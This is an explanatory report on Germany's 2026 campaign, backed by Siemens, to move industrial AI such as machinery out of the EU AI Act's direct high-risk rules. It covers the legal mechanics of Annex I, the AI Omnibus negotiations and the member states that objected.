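# Germany's push to exempt industrial AI from the EU AI Act, and the ten member states that objected

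## How the AI Act treated AI built into machines and medical devices

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. In April 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for exempting industrial AI from the Act, and the engineering group Siemens backed him. Ten member states opposed moving AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from the Act to the safety law for each kind of product. The amending law that followed, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took machinery out of most of the AI Act but left medical devices in. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

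"Industrial AI" is a political term for AI that companies use in factories or build into industrial products. The AI Act has no such category. Before the 2026 changes, the Act had a test for AI in regulated products, a set of duties for systems that met the test, and an annex that determined whether those duties applied directly. Much of the dispute was about that annex.

### Two routes to high-risk status

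The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. It does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, such as a conventional machine controller running fixed logic. The Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to.

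Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The list also applies in factories, since it covers AI that assigns tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or that monitors and evaluates their performance. An exemption for machines would therefore not change the rules for a factory's staff-monitoring software.

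The route through products, in Article 6(1), is the one that German industry and its critics fought over.

### The test for AI in products

In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and a system is high-risk only if it meets both. One of them contains two separate questions, so in practice a maker works through three:

1. Is the AI system a safety component of a product, or is it a product in its own right?
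2. Does a law listed in Annex I of the Act cover that product? Annex I lists sector laws, meaning EU product-safety laws that each deal with one kind of product, such as machinery, medical devices or toys.
3. Does that sector law require a third-party conformity assessment? A conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a product meets the law. In a third-party assessment an outside body takes part.

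A self-learning camera system that detects a person in a robot's work cell and stops the robot meets the test. It protects people, machinery law covers the robot, and from January 2027 that law requires an outside check on self-learning safety functions. A music recommender in a connected toy fails the first part of the test because it doesn't protect anyone and wouldn't hurt anyone if it failed.

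Most real cases are harder to classify. The fullest official guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission had to deliver the guidelines by 2 February 2026 but didn't put them out for comment until May. They are still a draft, so their interpretations are not final.

Under the 2024 definition, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Whether it fulfils a safety function depends on the purpose the provider chooses for the system and states in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. The provider has less control over the second test, which depends on what would happen if the system failed. The Commission's draft gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance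 to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only sets heating schedules from a household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only reduce comfort or waste money.

This second way of qualifying made the scope hard for machine builders to predict, because their equipment can injure people when almost any part of its control malfunctions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, states that the definition lacked the necessary clarity and adds a narrower description of a safety function.

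AI that is a product in its own right does not also have to be a safety component to be high-risk. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device by itself, for example, meets the first condition because it is the product. It is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, but not if the maker may assess it alone.

Whether a product needs outside assessment depends partly on the sector law that covers it. EU product law sets out assessment procedures lettered A to H. In module A, meant for simple, low-risk products, the maker checks its own work. The other procedures, alone or in combination, involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a state to assess conformity. Some sector laws allow module A without conditions, as for the safety of radio equipment. Others, including the laws on toys and machinery, allow it for certain products only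 if the maker follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a product the presumption of meeting the legal requirements they cover.

The European Commission considered a product "required" to undergo an outside assessment even if its maker could avoid one by following standards. On its reading, manufacturers could choose the assessment procedure but not the risk class. It cited the new toy safety law, whose preamble contains the same interpretation. The wording of Article 6(1) does not settle the question, but Article 43(3) supports the Commission because it sets conditions for makers of high-risk products who want to opt out of third-party assessment. Those conditions would serve no purpose if having that option meant the product's AI was not high-risk. As a result, the draft treats AI safety components as high-risk across the Machinery Regulation's whole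 list of hazardous categories, which includes hand-fed saws and presses.

### What a high-risk system had to satisfy

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 and 17 set the following requirements for providers.

- Risk management (Article 9): identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life. Test the system before sale against measures fixed in advance.
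- Data (Article 10): use training and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Look for bias in the data and correct it.
- Technical documentation (Article 11): prepare a file, before sale, from which authorities and notified bodies can judge whether the system complies.
- Logs (Article 12): build the system so that it records events automatically over its lifetime.
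- Information for users (Article 13): explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and in which circumstances it may create risks.
- Human oversight (Article 14): design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, overrule it and bring it to a safe halt.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): keep all three at an appropriate level, including against attackers who corrupt the training data or feed the system deceptive inputs.
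- Quality management (Article 17): keep written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and set out who in the company answers for each.

The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that it complies, attach the CE marking (which shows that a product meets EU requirements) and keep the paperwork for ten years.

Much of this would be familiar to manufacturers of lifts or pressure vessels, who already assess risks and keep technical files. The rules on training data and bias would be less familiar, as would the duty to consider fundamental rights such as non-discrimination alongside physical safety. Under the 2024 timetable, the duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. When Merz spoke in April 2026, makers of machines and medical devices did not yet have to meet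 these duties.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I divides the sector laws into two lists. A system can pass the Article 6(1) test under either list, but the effect is very different depending on which one applies.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Sector laws in the 2024 text | Twelve: machinery; toys; recreational craft; lifts; equipment for explosive atmospheres; radio equipment; pressure equipment; cableway installations; personal protective equipment; gas appliances; medical devices; in vitro diagnostic medical devices (tests on samples such as blood) | Eight: civil aviation security; two- and three-wheel vehicles; agricultural and forestry vehicles; marine equipment; railways; motor vehicles (two laws); civil aviation, as regards drones |
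| The AI Act's high-risk duties | Apply directly | Reach products only through rules under the sector law |

The Section A laws and the AI Act follow the same template, the New Legislative Framework. A law on this template states what a product must achieve, harmonised standards supply the technical detail, and the maker declares that the product complies. The Act's duties could therefore be added to those in the Section A laws without much adjustment. The Section B laws do not follow the template, and several of them require official approval of a vehicle type before sale.

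Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly all of the Act, leaving only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112. Article 6(1) classifies the system as high-risk. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Article 112 provides for periodic review of the Act. The provision on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes, applies only once the sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

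The Commission's draft guidelines give lane assistance in a car as an example of a possible safety component. Even if it counts as high-risk, its maker has no obligations under Articles 9 to 15 until the Commission has written matching rules for motor vehicles. The phrase "taken into account" also leaves the Commission room to decide how much of each duty to carry over. Section B therefore postpones the AI rules until the sector rules are written, rather than exempting products permanently.

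Moving a law from one list to the other is therefore a small edit with a large effect. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that lawmakers made this edit for machinery in 2026.

### What machinery law itself requires of self-learning systems

Machinery law was already changing when the dispute began. The Machinery Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act's Section A named the old directive, but under Article 51 of the new regulation, such references count as references to the regulation. Machine builders therefore faced new machinery rules in January 2027 and, on the original timetable, the AI Act's product duties just over six months later.

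The regulation that replaces the old machinery directive also covers software that learns. The six categories in Part A of its Annex I include components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, whether sold separately or built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that third-party assessment is compulsory for all six. When the learning system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system, not the rest of the machine.

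The regulation's safety requirements, in its Annex III, add several duties for machines that change their own behaviour:

- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably emerge later, as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way its designers intended.
- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and this holds during the learning phase as well.
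- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate to operators, in a form they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

General rules on control systems also require protection against foreseeable malicious interference and a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload.

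Several of these provisions overlap with the AI Act. Both laws require risk assessment over the product's life, records of what the system did, resistance to attack and a way for people to intervene. The details differ. For example, the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for one year. Unlike the AI Act, the provisions on self-learning machines set no standards for training data. They protect health and safety but do not mention non-discrimination or other fundamental rights.

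The two laws also differ in which systems they cover. Machinery law defines a safety component as something a company sells separately and the machine can run without. The AI Act's definition has neither limit, and the Commission's draft treats it as independent of the definitions in sector law. The machinery rules on learning systems apply only to behaviour that evolves. A model that its maker trains once and then freezes can be an AI system under the AI Act, but it is less clear whether it is "self-evolving". Such a model might still need an outside check as a device for detecting people, which the Machinery Regulation lists in Part B of its Annex I. For Part B products, the maker can rely on its own assessment instead if it applies suitable harmonised standards.

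### The Act's devices against duplication

Industry's complaint about double regulation is that a product under Section A must meet both the AI Act and its sector law on the same point. The 2024 text of the Act already contained four provisions to address this.

Article 8(2) lets providers build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that their sector law already requires. The European Commission's *Article 8* page presents this as a way to simplify a provider's work. Article 9(10) likewise lets companies add AI risks to a risk management process they already run under another EU law, and Article 17(3) lets companies add the AI Act's quality management requirements to their existing quality systems.

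Under Article 43(3), the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in its sector law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. A notified body under the sector law may check those requirements too, if it has passed a review against some of the AI Act's criteria for such bodies. Related articles allow a single technical file and a single declaration of conformity, so a maker of infusion pumps, for example, would deal with one assessment, one file and one CE marking.

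These mechanisms merge procedures but don't remove any requirements, so the European Commission was too generous when it concluded in its draft guidelines that they avoid any possible duplication of compliance efforts. Where the AI Act and the sector law both regulate logs or cybersecurity, the maker prepares one file but must still work out what each law requires and satisfy both.

Article 43(3) could even add work. Some sector laws let a manufacturer certify its own product, without a notified body, if it follows harmonised standards for all the sector's requirements. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the AI Act's requirements. Those AI standards were late, and the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amending law cites the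 delay as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. Until the standards or substitutes exist, a manufacturer that could otherwise have certified a machine itself needs a notified body if the machine contains high-risk AI.

### How the EU makes and changes such a law

The AI Act is a regulation, so it directly binds companies in every member state. Germany could not exempt its own manufacturers by passing a national law. It needed the EU to amend the Act, and three institutions share that work.

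The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each work out a position and can demand changes. The proposal becomes law only if both adopt the same text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, so even a large country cannot pass a change alone. Negotiators from the three institutions try to agree on a shared text in talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then vote on the result.

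Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 13 March 2024. According to the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), once the Council approves that position, the act is adopted in Parliament's wording. The 2026 amendments followed the same procedure, with Parliament voting on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

A law can also empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement the law or amend limited parts of it. Parliament or the Council can veto them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use this power to add uses to Annex III or remove them, but not to move a sector law from Section A to Section B. That move requires a new law passed by Parliament and the Council.

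## How an exemption for industry reached the EU's agenda, March 2025 to March 2026

In March 2025, the parties negotiating Germany's next government discussed reopening the AI Act. The Act had been in force for less than eight months, and its duties for products were more than two years away. For most of the following year, Germany pressed mainly for a later start. The plan to move machinery and other products from Section A to Section B entered the negotiations through the European Parliament, which adopted it on 26 March 2026.

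### The German coalition talks

Merz's conservatives, the CDU and CSU, opened coalition talks with the Social Democrats (SPD) on 13 March 2025. A working group on digital policy, Koalitionsarbeitsgruppe 3, dealt with AI. Its interim paper of 22 March, *Digitales* (2025), used square brackets to mark wording the negotiators had not yet agreed. One bracketed sentence called for cutting burdens on business and for revising the AI Act, or at least developing it further as its technical and legal details took shape. The law firm Noerr also considered the point still controversial in *On artificial intelligence in the coalition negotiations* (2025).

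In the text outside the brackets, the two sides agreed that Germany should apply the Act with little bureaucracy and should not split up market surveillance, the official checks on products already on sale. They listed industrial AI, along with cars and health care, as a field where research should reach the market faster, but did not link it to an exemption.

The paper leaked within days. On 26 March the regulatory news service MLex reported the demand in *Germany's new government may ask for EU AI Act revision* (Bertuzzi, 2025). German AI founders welcomed the demand. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025) quoted Daniel Khachab, founder of the food-ordering software company Choco, saying the Act "has to go". Jonas Andrulis of the AI developer Aleph Alpha favoured less complexity but worried that a revision might take a while and create new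 uncertainty in the meantime.

The parties dropped the demand to amend the AI Act during the coalition talks, as Noerr's *The role of artificial intelligence in the 21st legislative period* (2025) pointed out. In the final agreement of 9 April (SPD copy, *Koalitionsvertrag 2025*, 2025), they undertook to work for lower burdens on business as the EU specified the Act's details. They also made a commitment, which did not name the AI Act, to adapt the EU's digital laws to the fast pace of development. Merz's government therefore started without an agreed aim of amending the Act, but this wording was broad enough to allow it.

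### Germany asks for more time

The European Commission was meanwhile preparing a wider effort to cut red tape. The effort drew on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who argued that accumulated regulation was holding companies back. Industry groups pressed for the AI Act to be included. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, published detailed recommendations in June 2025. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including the high-risk duties, and complained of "unclear, overlapping" rules. The Commission declined to offer a general grace period at that stage, as Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

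By then Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, had begun to argue for a shorter delay. On 23 October 2025 Germany submitted a position paper for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's planned package of changes to digital laws. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the paper ran to more than ten pages and followed weeks of negotiation inside the government. Its main request on AI was to postpone the high-risk duties by one year for both sensitive uses under Annex III and products under Annex I. The duties for products would then apply from August 2028.

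The government also wanted to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some users of high-risk systems must carry out, and to extend relief for the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. It asked for much less on machinery. It wanted the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to define shared terms in the same way, including those for necessary safety measures.

At this point, Germany defended the Act's basic design. *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025) describes an informal paper in which Germany warned against any fundamental change to the law's structure or objectives. Denmark, which then chaired the Council, wanted a more sweeping overhaul, while the Netherlands preferred clearer enforcement to later deadlines. But a few months later, Germany was seeking a structural change, and Denmark was among the governments arguing against it.

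Wildberger's ministry justified the delay by saying that companies needed time to apply European standards that did not yet exist. Wildberger went further at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, where he favoured a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, according to Euronews's report *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). Under this approach, companies would first build products and then look hard at whether they were safe. The French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, also backed a postponement, saying that the Act brought too many uncertainties.

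Missing standards are a reason to wait until the standards are ready. Wildberger's preference for building first is a separate argument, an objection to checking for risks before sale. Moving industrial AI from the AI Act to machinery law would not resolve that objection, because machinery law also makes manufacturers assess a machine before they sell it.

### What the Commission proposed in November 2025

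The European Commission presented its changes to the AI Act the next day, 19 November, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the AI Omnibus. The proposal was mainly meant to address two delays. European standards bodies had not finished the standards for high-risk AI, and many member states had not named the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act required. Companies therefore faced a deadline without technical instructions for meeting it and, in some countries, without an authority to consult.

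Germany had contributed to the second delay. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up their enforcement arrangements, but the Bundestag was still debating Germany's bill on 20 March 2026. In the Council, Germany suggested a later deadline for naming national supervisors, or a pause before the Commission acted against late states. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of comments from 21 governments, Ireland supported considering that idea.

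Because standards were missing, the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to its confirmation that standards or other aids to compliance were available. The duties would start six months after that confirmation for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for AI in products. Without the confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A machine builder could gain at most a year, the delay Germany had requested for products. Providers of Annex III systems, such as software that sorts job applications, could gain up to sixteen months.

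Niestadt (2026), in the European Parliament research briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the other main changes. Several were of interest to industry:

- Bodies that wanted to check products under both the AI Act and a sector law could apply once and go through one review.
- Companies that had just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise would get the same simpler paperwork and gentler treatment on fines.
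- Providers would no longer have to register an Annex III system that they had judged not to be high-risk.
- The duty on companies to make sure their staff understood AI would become a task for governments and the Commission to promote.

The Commission estimated the savings at up to €429.5 million a year. More than half came from the change to the rules on staff knowledge, and between €68 million and €204 million from the later dates. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Some of those affected disagreed, and EU guidelines call for such an assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. When Parliament later took up a much larger change, the transfer of whole sectors, no official study of the AI Omnibus had therefore compared that change with the alternatives.

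The Commission kept machinery in Section A and did not change the definition of a safety component. The only sector law it amended was the regulation on civil aviation, which was already in Section B. It proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate reform of medical device law. It left the broader question of overlap to a "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together, which it opened the same day with a consultation that ran until 11 March 2026.

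German manufacturers were already dissatisfied after seeing a leaked draft. ZVEI, the association of the electrical and digital industry, said the changes failed to address "core structural problems", as Besliu reported. Consumer and civil rights groups also objected, but for different reasons. The consumer organisation BEUC said the proposal went far beyond targeted changes, and Laura Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the delays that led to the postponement "both foreseeable and avoidable". Small firms were less interested in rewriting the law than the large associations. In the Commission's consultation that autumn, they asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than legal changes, according to Niestadt.

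### Ten governments ask about machinery law

Cyprus took over the chair of the Council in January 2026 and had to get the 27 governments to agree on a common position. Its first draft, explained in a note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), replaced the movable date with fixed ones: 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The presidency argued that companies needed certainty. The draft also restored the duty to register systems judged not to be high-risk. The note listed no change to machinery's place in Annex I. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* described the draft as a check on the Commission's plans.

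In February ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, urged the EU to clarify how the AI Act and machinery law overlapped and to set more realistic deadlines. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* called the appeal surprising because the Act already set out how it related to other industrial laws. But the Act did this mainly for procedures. A manufacturer could combine the paperwork for both laws and still not know whether it needed an outside check for a component that only one of them treated as a safety component.

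Germany belonged to the February group, which was different from the group of ten that in April opposed Germany's push to move products to sector law. A government could ask the EU to explain an overlap without committing to remove machinery from the Act. Spain, for example, joined the February appeal but later argued against the transfer. In *AI omnibus simplification without deregulation*, Spain, Slovenia and Denmark wrote that sector laws on machinery, finance and medical devices predated AI as a regulatory category, and that none was designed to deal with training data or algorithmic bias.

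In Parliament, by contrast, several political groups were already asking for exemptions. Digital Watch reported what three of them wanted. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes the CDU and CSU, wanted all industrial sectors to move to a lighter regime. The liberal Renew group sought broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that companies sell to other companies. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), further to the right, wanted fewer duties for systems without a safety role. Renew's exemptions could cover software with no link to a regulated product, whereas the EPP's demand followed the list of industrial sectors.

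The duties for Annex III uses would start on 2 August 2026 unless the EU changed the law first, so time was short. Denmark told the other governments that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective, and Finland opposed additions that might complicate and slow the talks. Digital Watch expected the larger changes for industry to wait for the fitness check.

### The Council's position and Parliament's

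DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) proposed that lawmakers first adopt the postponement under an accelerated procedure, then examine the rest of the Act without deadline pressure. It also called for machinery to follow medical devices into Section B. In a joint letter on 12 March, several business organisations asked the Council and Parliament to regulate AI through sector law wherever EU product-safety law already applied.

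The Council agreed its negotiating position the next day, without any such transfer. The presidency said in the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* that it had worked "with urgency" so that the Act could apply on time. Parliament's lead committees, on the internal market and civil liberties, adopted their report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Outdoor Group (2026). The full Parliament followed on 26 March.

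In *What is really on the table as Trilogues begin?*, the law firm A&O Shearman compared the two positions, which were close on dates but far apart on products.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for AI in products start | 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other aids exist; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
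| Sector laws in Section A | Machinery stays | No transfer | All move to Section B |
| Safety functions | No change | No change | Features purely for convenience, automation or optimisation do not count unless their failure creates a safety risk |
| Cybersecurity | No change | No change | Systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting the overlapping parts of Article 15 |
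| Bodies that assess products | One application for both laws | Keeps the single application | Deletes it |
| Annex III systems judged not high-risk | No registration | Registration | Registration |

Parliament's transfer covered everything in Section A, from toys to medical devices, not just machines. Parliament also amended the sector laws so that the AI Act's requirements could be added to each of them. With Section A empty, a joint application for the AI Act and a Section A law would have had little purpose, which may explain why Parliament deleted the joint application.

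Even without the transfer, the narrower reading of safety functions would have given firms a firmer basis for treating software that could do no harm as outside the high-risk rules. Software that optimises a machine's speed would still have counted as a safety component if a fault in it endangered people, but not merely because it optimised speed.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026) defended the transfer in a Q&A published after the vote. It denied that it was asking for deregulation and said that AI requirements would become part of each sector's rules instead of being added on top. Parliament's press office, however, wrote in a headline in its 26 March press release that AI Act obligations "can be less stringent" for products under sector laws. Nobody had yet written the rules that would have determined how much less stringent the obligations would be, so neither description could be checked against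 a text.

### Who carried the vote in Parliament

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act changes by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Arba Kokalari (EPP, Sweden) and Michael McNamara (Renew, Ireland) steered it through (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The plenary largely confirmed the committees' text, MLex reported in *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026).

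By Digital Watch's account, the centre-right EPP and its allies, Renew and ECR, together held just under the 361 seats needed for a majority in the 720-seat parliament, so more than 200 of the 569 votes in favour must have come from other members. The totals do not show how each group voted. Such broad support was a marked change from November, when Euronews reported that members of groups as far apart as The Left and Renew intended to vote against the Commission's plans, which then included changes to data protection law.

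Members who voted for the package may not have supported exempting industry, because they were also voting to fix the new dates, keep the registration duty and ban "nudifier" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A member who cared most about the ban had good reason to accept the rest. The clearest evidence of support for the transfer itself is the EPP's earlier demand, which covered every industrial sector and so was close to moving all of Section A.

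The groups stated their reasons more sharply in June, when they debated the final law. By then Parliament had given up most of the transfer. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Renew, the ECR and two groups further to the right thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left thought the Act had not needed reopening and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the ban on nudifier systems.

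Germany's government was still speaking in general terms in the week of the March committee vote. On 20 March, in his speech *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026), Wildberger told the Bundestag about a Munich founder whose AI made production up to 20 per cent more efficient and whose first customer was an American company. He blamed slower and more complicated rules in Europe. He said the government was pressing for improvements through the AI Omnibus, but did not mention moving machinery to Section B.

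Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission began on the day of the plenary vote, with the aim of a deal by 28 April. The member states first responded to the transfer at a meeting on 1 April. The presidency recorded in a later note to the governments that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change to the structure of the Act (Council of the EU, 17 April 2026).

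## What Merz and Siemens said at the Hannover trade fair, April 2026

Merz publicly took up industry's demand on Sunday 19 April 2026, when he opened the Hannover Messe, the world's largest industrial trade fair, where industrial AI was a main theme. Negotiators hoped to finish the AI Omnibus by 28 April. At the fair on Monday 20 April, his digital minister criticised the Council's position. The same day, Bloomberg published an interview in which Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said the company would favour the United States and China if the EU did not change its rules.

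### Merz's opening speech

Merz pledged to work for lighter European AI rules and, "wenn möglich" ("if possible"), to detach industrial AI from them, with the qualifier applying only to the second aim. He called the rules a corset that was too tight (Edinger, 2026, *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*).

English-language reports translated Merz's qualifier differently. Rinke and Burger's Reuters report, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, used "where possible", which could mean that Merz had only some kinds of industrial AI in mind. The German is closer to "if possible", the wording in heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, and expresses doubt about whether he could get an exemption at all. Bloomberg's report, published in The Star as *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), quoted the second half of the sentence without the qualifier, which made the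 pledge sound firmer than it was. Merz had reason to be cautious because on 1 April the other governments had shown no support for Parliament's transfer.

The verb he used, *herauslösen*, means to take something out of a larger whole. He did not say in that sentence whether industrial AI should then come under sector law or under no AI rules at all. He also did not mention the AI Act by name, its annexes or any type of product there.

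According to Rinke and Burger's summary, Merz said that AI for industrial use needed more regulatory freedom than AI in other areas, such as consumer use. The press reports include no test for telling industrial from consumer use, and the AI Act does not classify systems by who buys them.

Merz also argued that the rules were out of date. According to heise online, he said Brussels had planned them many years earlier without anticipating how widely AI would be used. Germany had taken part in that planning, and Edinger pointed out that Germany, France and Italy had obtained many exceptions and softer rules in the last stage of the negotiations on the Act.

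The economic gains Merz named were greater efficiency and productivity, better use of resources and, "above all", lower costs, which together would make industrial production more competitive. These are benefits of using AI, so they would count as benefits of an exemption only if the Act was keeping companies from using it, as Busch and the trade associations claimed. The German Federal Government's English summary of the speech, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), lists the gains but leaves out the pledge on AI rules.

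### What Merz and Wildberger said on 20 April

The next day Merz spoke at an event held by Made for Germany, an initiative of more than 100 companies that had announced around €800 billion of investment in the country. Busch co-founded the initiative. The event was titled "Industrial AI: From Strategy to Scale", according to the German Federal Government's *Technological progress and digital transformation* (2026).

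Merz (2026), in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, did not repeat the pledge on AI rules there. He came closest when discussing small and medium-sized companies, which he thought had the greatest potential for using AI because of the data they already held. He said his government was open to changing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, or other rules if using that data required it. He acknowledged that many people feared for their jobs, but said that AI would help create and preserve skilled industrial work if Germany now handled it well. He added that a year or two earlier he would not have believed the country could still catch up in industrial AI.

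Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said the same day that the Council's proposal for the AI Omnibus did not go far enough (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*). The Council, where Germany has a seat, had adopted that position five weeks earlier. He wanted fewer "cascades" of regulation and no double requirements for high-risk AI systems, especially in already regulated industries.

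That demand was more specific than his general call for improvements in the Bundestag in March, but it still left open how to remove the double requirements. Lawmakers could move products to Section B, as Parliament wanted, or leave them in Section A and exempt them from individual duties that sector law already covered.

### What Busch threatened and what Siemens had already planned

Busch said Siemens would prioritise AI investment in the United States and China if the EU did not adapt its rules, according to Bloomberg. He also said, without that condition, that most of the company's €1 billion for industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Bloomberg paraphrased both statements rather than quoting him directly.

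Other outlets changed the message slightly. Edinger merged the two statements, reporting that the whole €1 billion would go mainly to the United States and China if the AI Act stayed unchanged. All About Industries, a trade publication, reported that "a large portion" of the money "could" go to the United States. If that softer version is right, even the American share was still undecided.

Siemens had announced the money in a press release on 13 November 2025, five months before the fair. It promised more than €1 billion over three years to expand its AI products and did not divide the sum by region (Siemens, 2025).

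| | Siemens's plan, November 2025 | Bloomberg's report of the interview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than €1 billion over three years | €1 billion |
| United States | A key focus country, no amount given | Most of the money, with no condition |
| China | A key focus country, no amount given | A priority, along with the United States, if the EU does not adapt its rules; no amount given |
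| Europe | Siemens "will keep investing", no amount given | No amount given |
| Reason | Siemens invests more where its markets grow | Europe's regulatory burden |

Busch was therefore talking about where existing money would go. He did not announce a new investment or cancel one in Europe, and Bloomberg reported no project, site or deadline. Siemens had never published a regional split of the money, so outsiders could not tell how much, if any, he was moving away from Europe.

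Siemens also had commercial reasons to look abroad. It expected its markets to grow by about 6 per cent a year in the United States and nearly 4 per cent in China over the next five years. A few weeks before the fair, it held an industrial AI summit in Beijing. The research firm Forrester, quoted in All About Industries, saw the choice of city as a sign of how central China had become to the company's AI strategy. Regulation may also have influenced the decision, but how much is unclear from the interview alone.

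Busch argued that the AI Act and the Data Act both "miss the mark" because they treat industrial AI like consumer applications and add new oversight in areas that sector rules already cover. The Data Act gives factories and other users of connected products rights to the data those products generate. Busch called it "complete nonsense" to treat industrial and machine data like personal data, and said he could not explain to shareholders why he was investing where he was "being held back".

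Moving machinery to Section B would have addressed only the complaint about the AI Act, but Busch's condition also required changes to the Data Act. The AI Omnibus did not amend the Data Act, which the Commission was revising through a separate proposal in the same package. Busch considered the Commission's proposed changes too limited to ease the burden much, according to The Star.

### Who else in industry backed the call

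VDMA, the association of German machine builders, supported Merz. Its deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, said in a statement on the trilogue that the chancellor's call came "at exactly the right time". He wanted to avoid double regulation of AI in machinery and said this was possible without creating loopholes, because machine safety law was already strict and covered AI.

In a paper written during the same negotiations, VDMA said that at least the Machinery Regulation had to move to Section B. If lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, VDMA preferred to keep the original Act, because a halfway solution might cause more confusion than it removed. It still called merging Sections A and B the most elegant solution.

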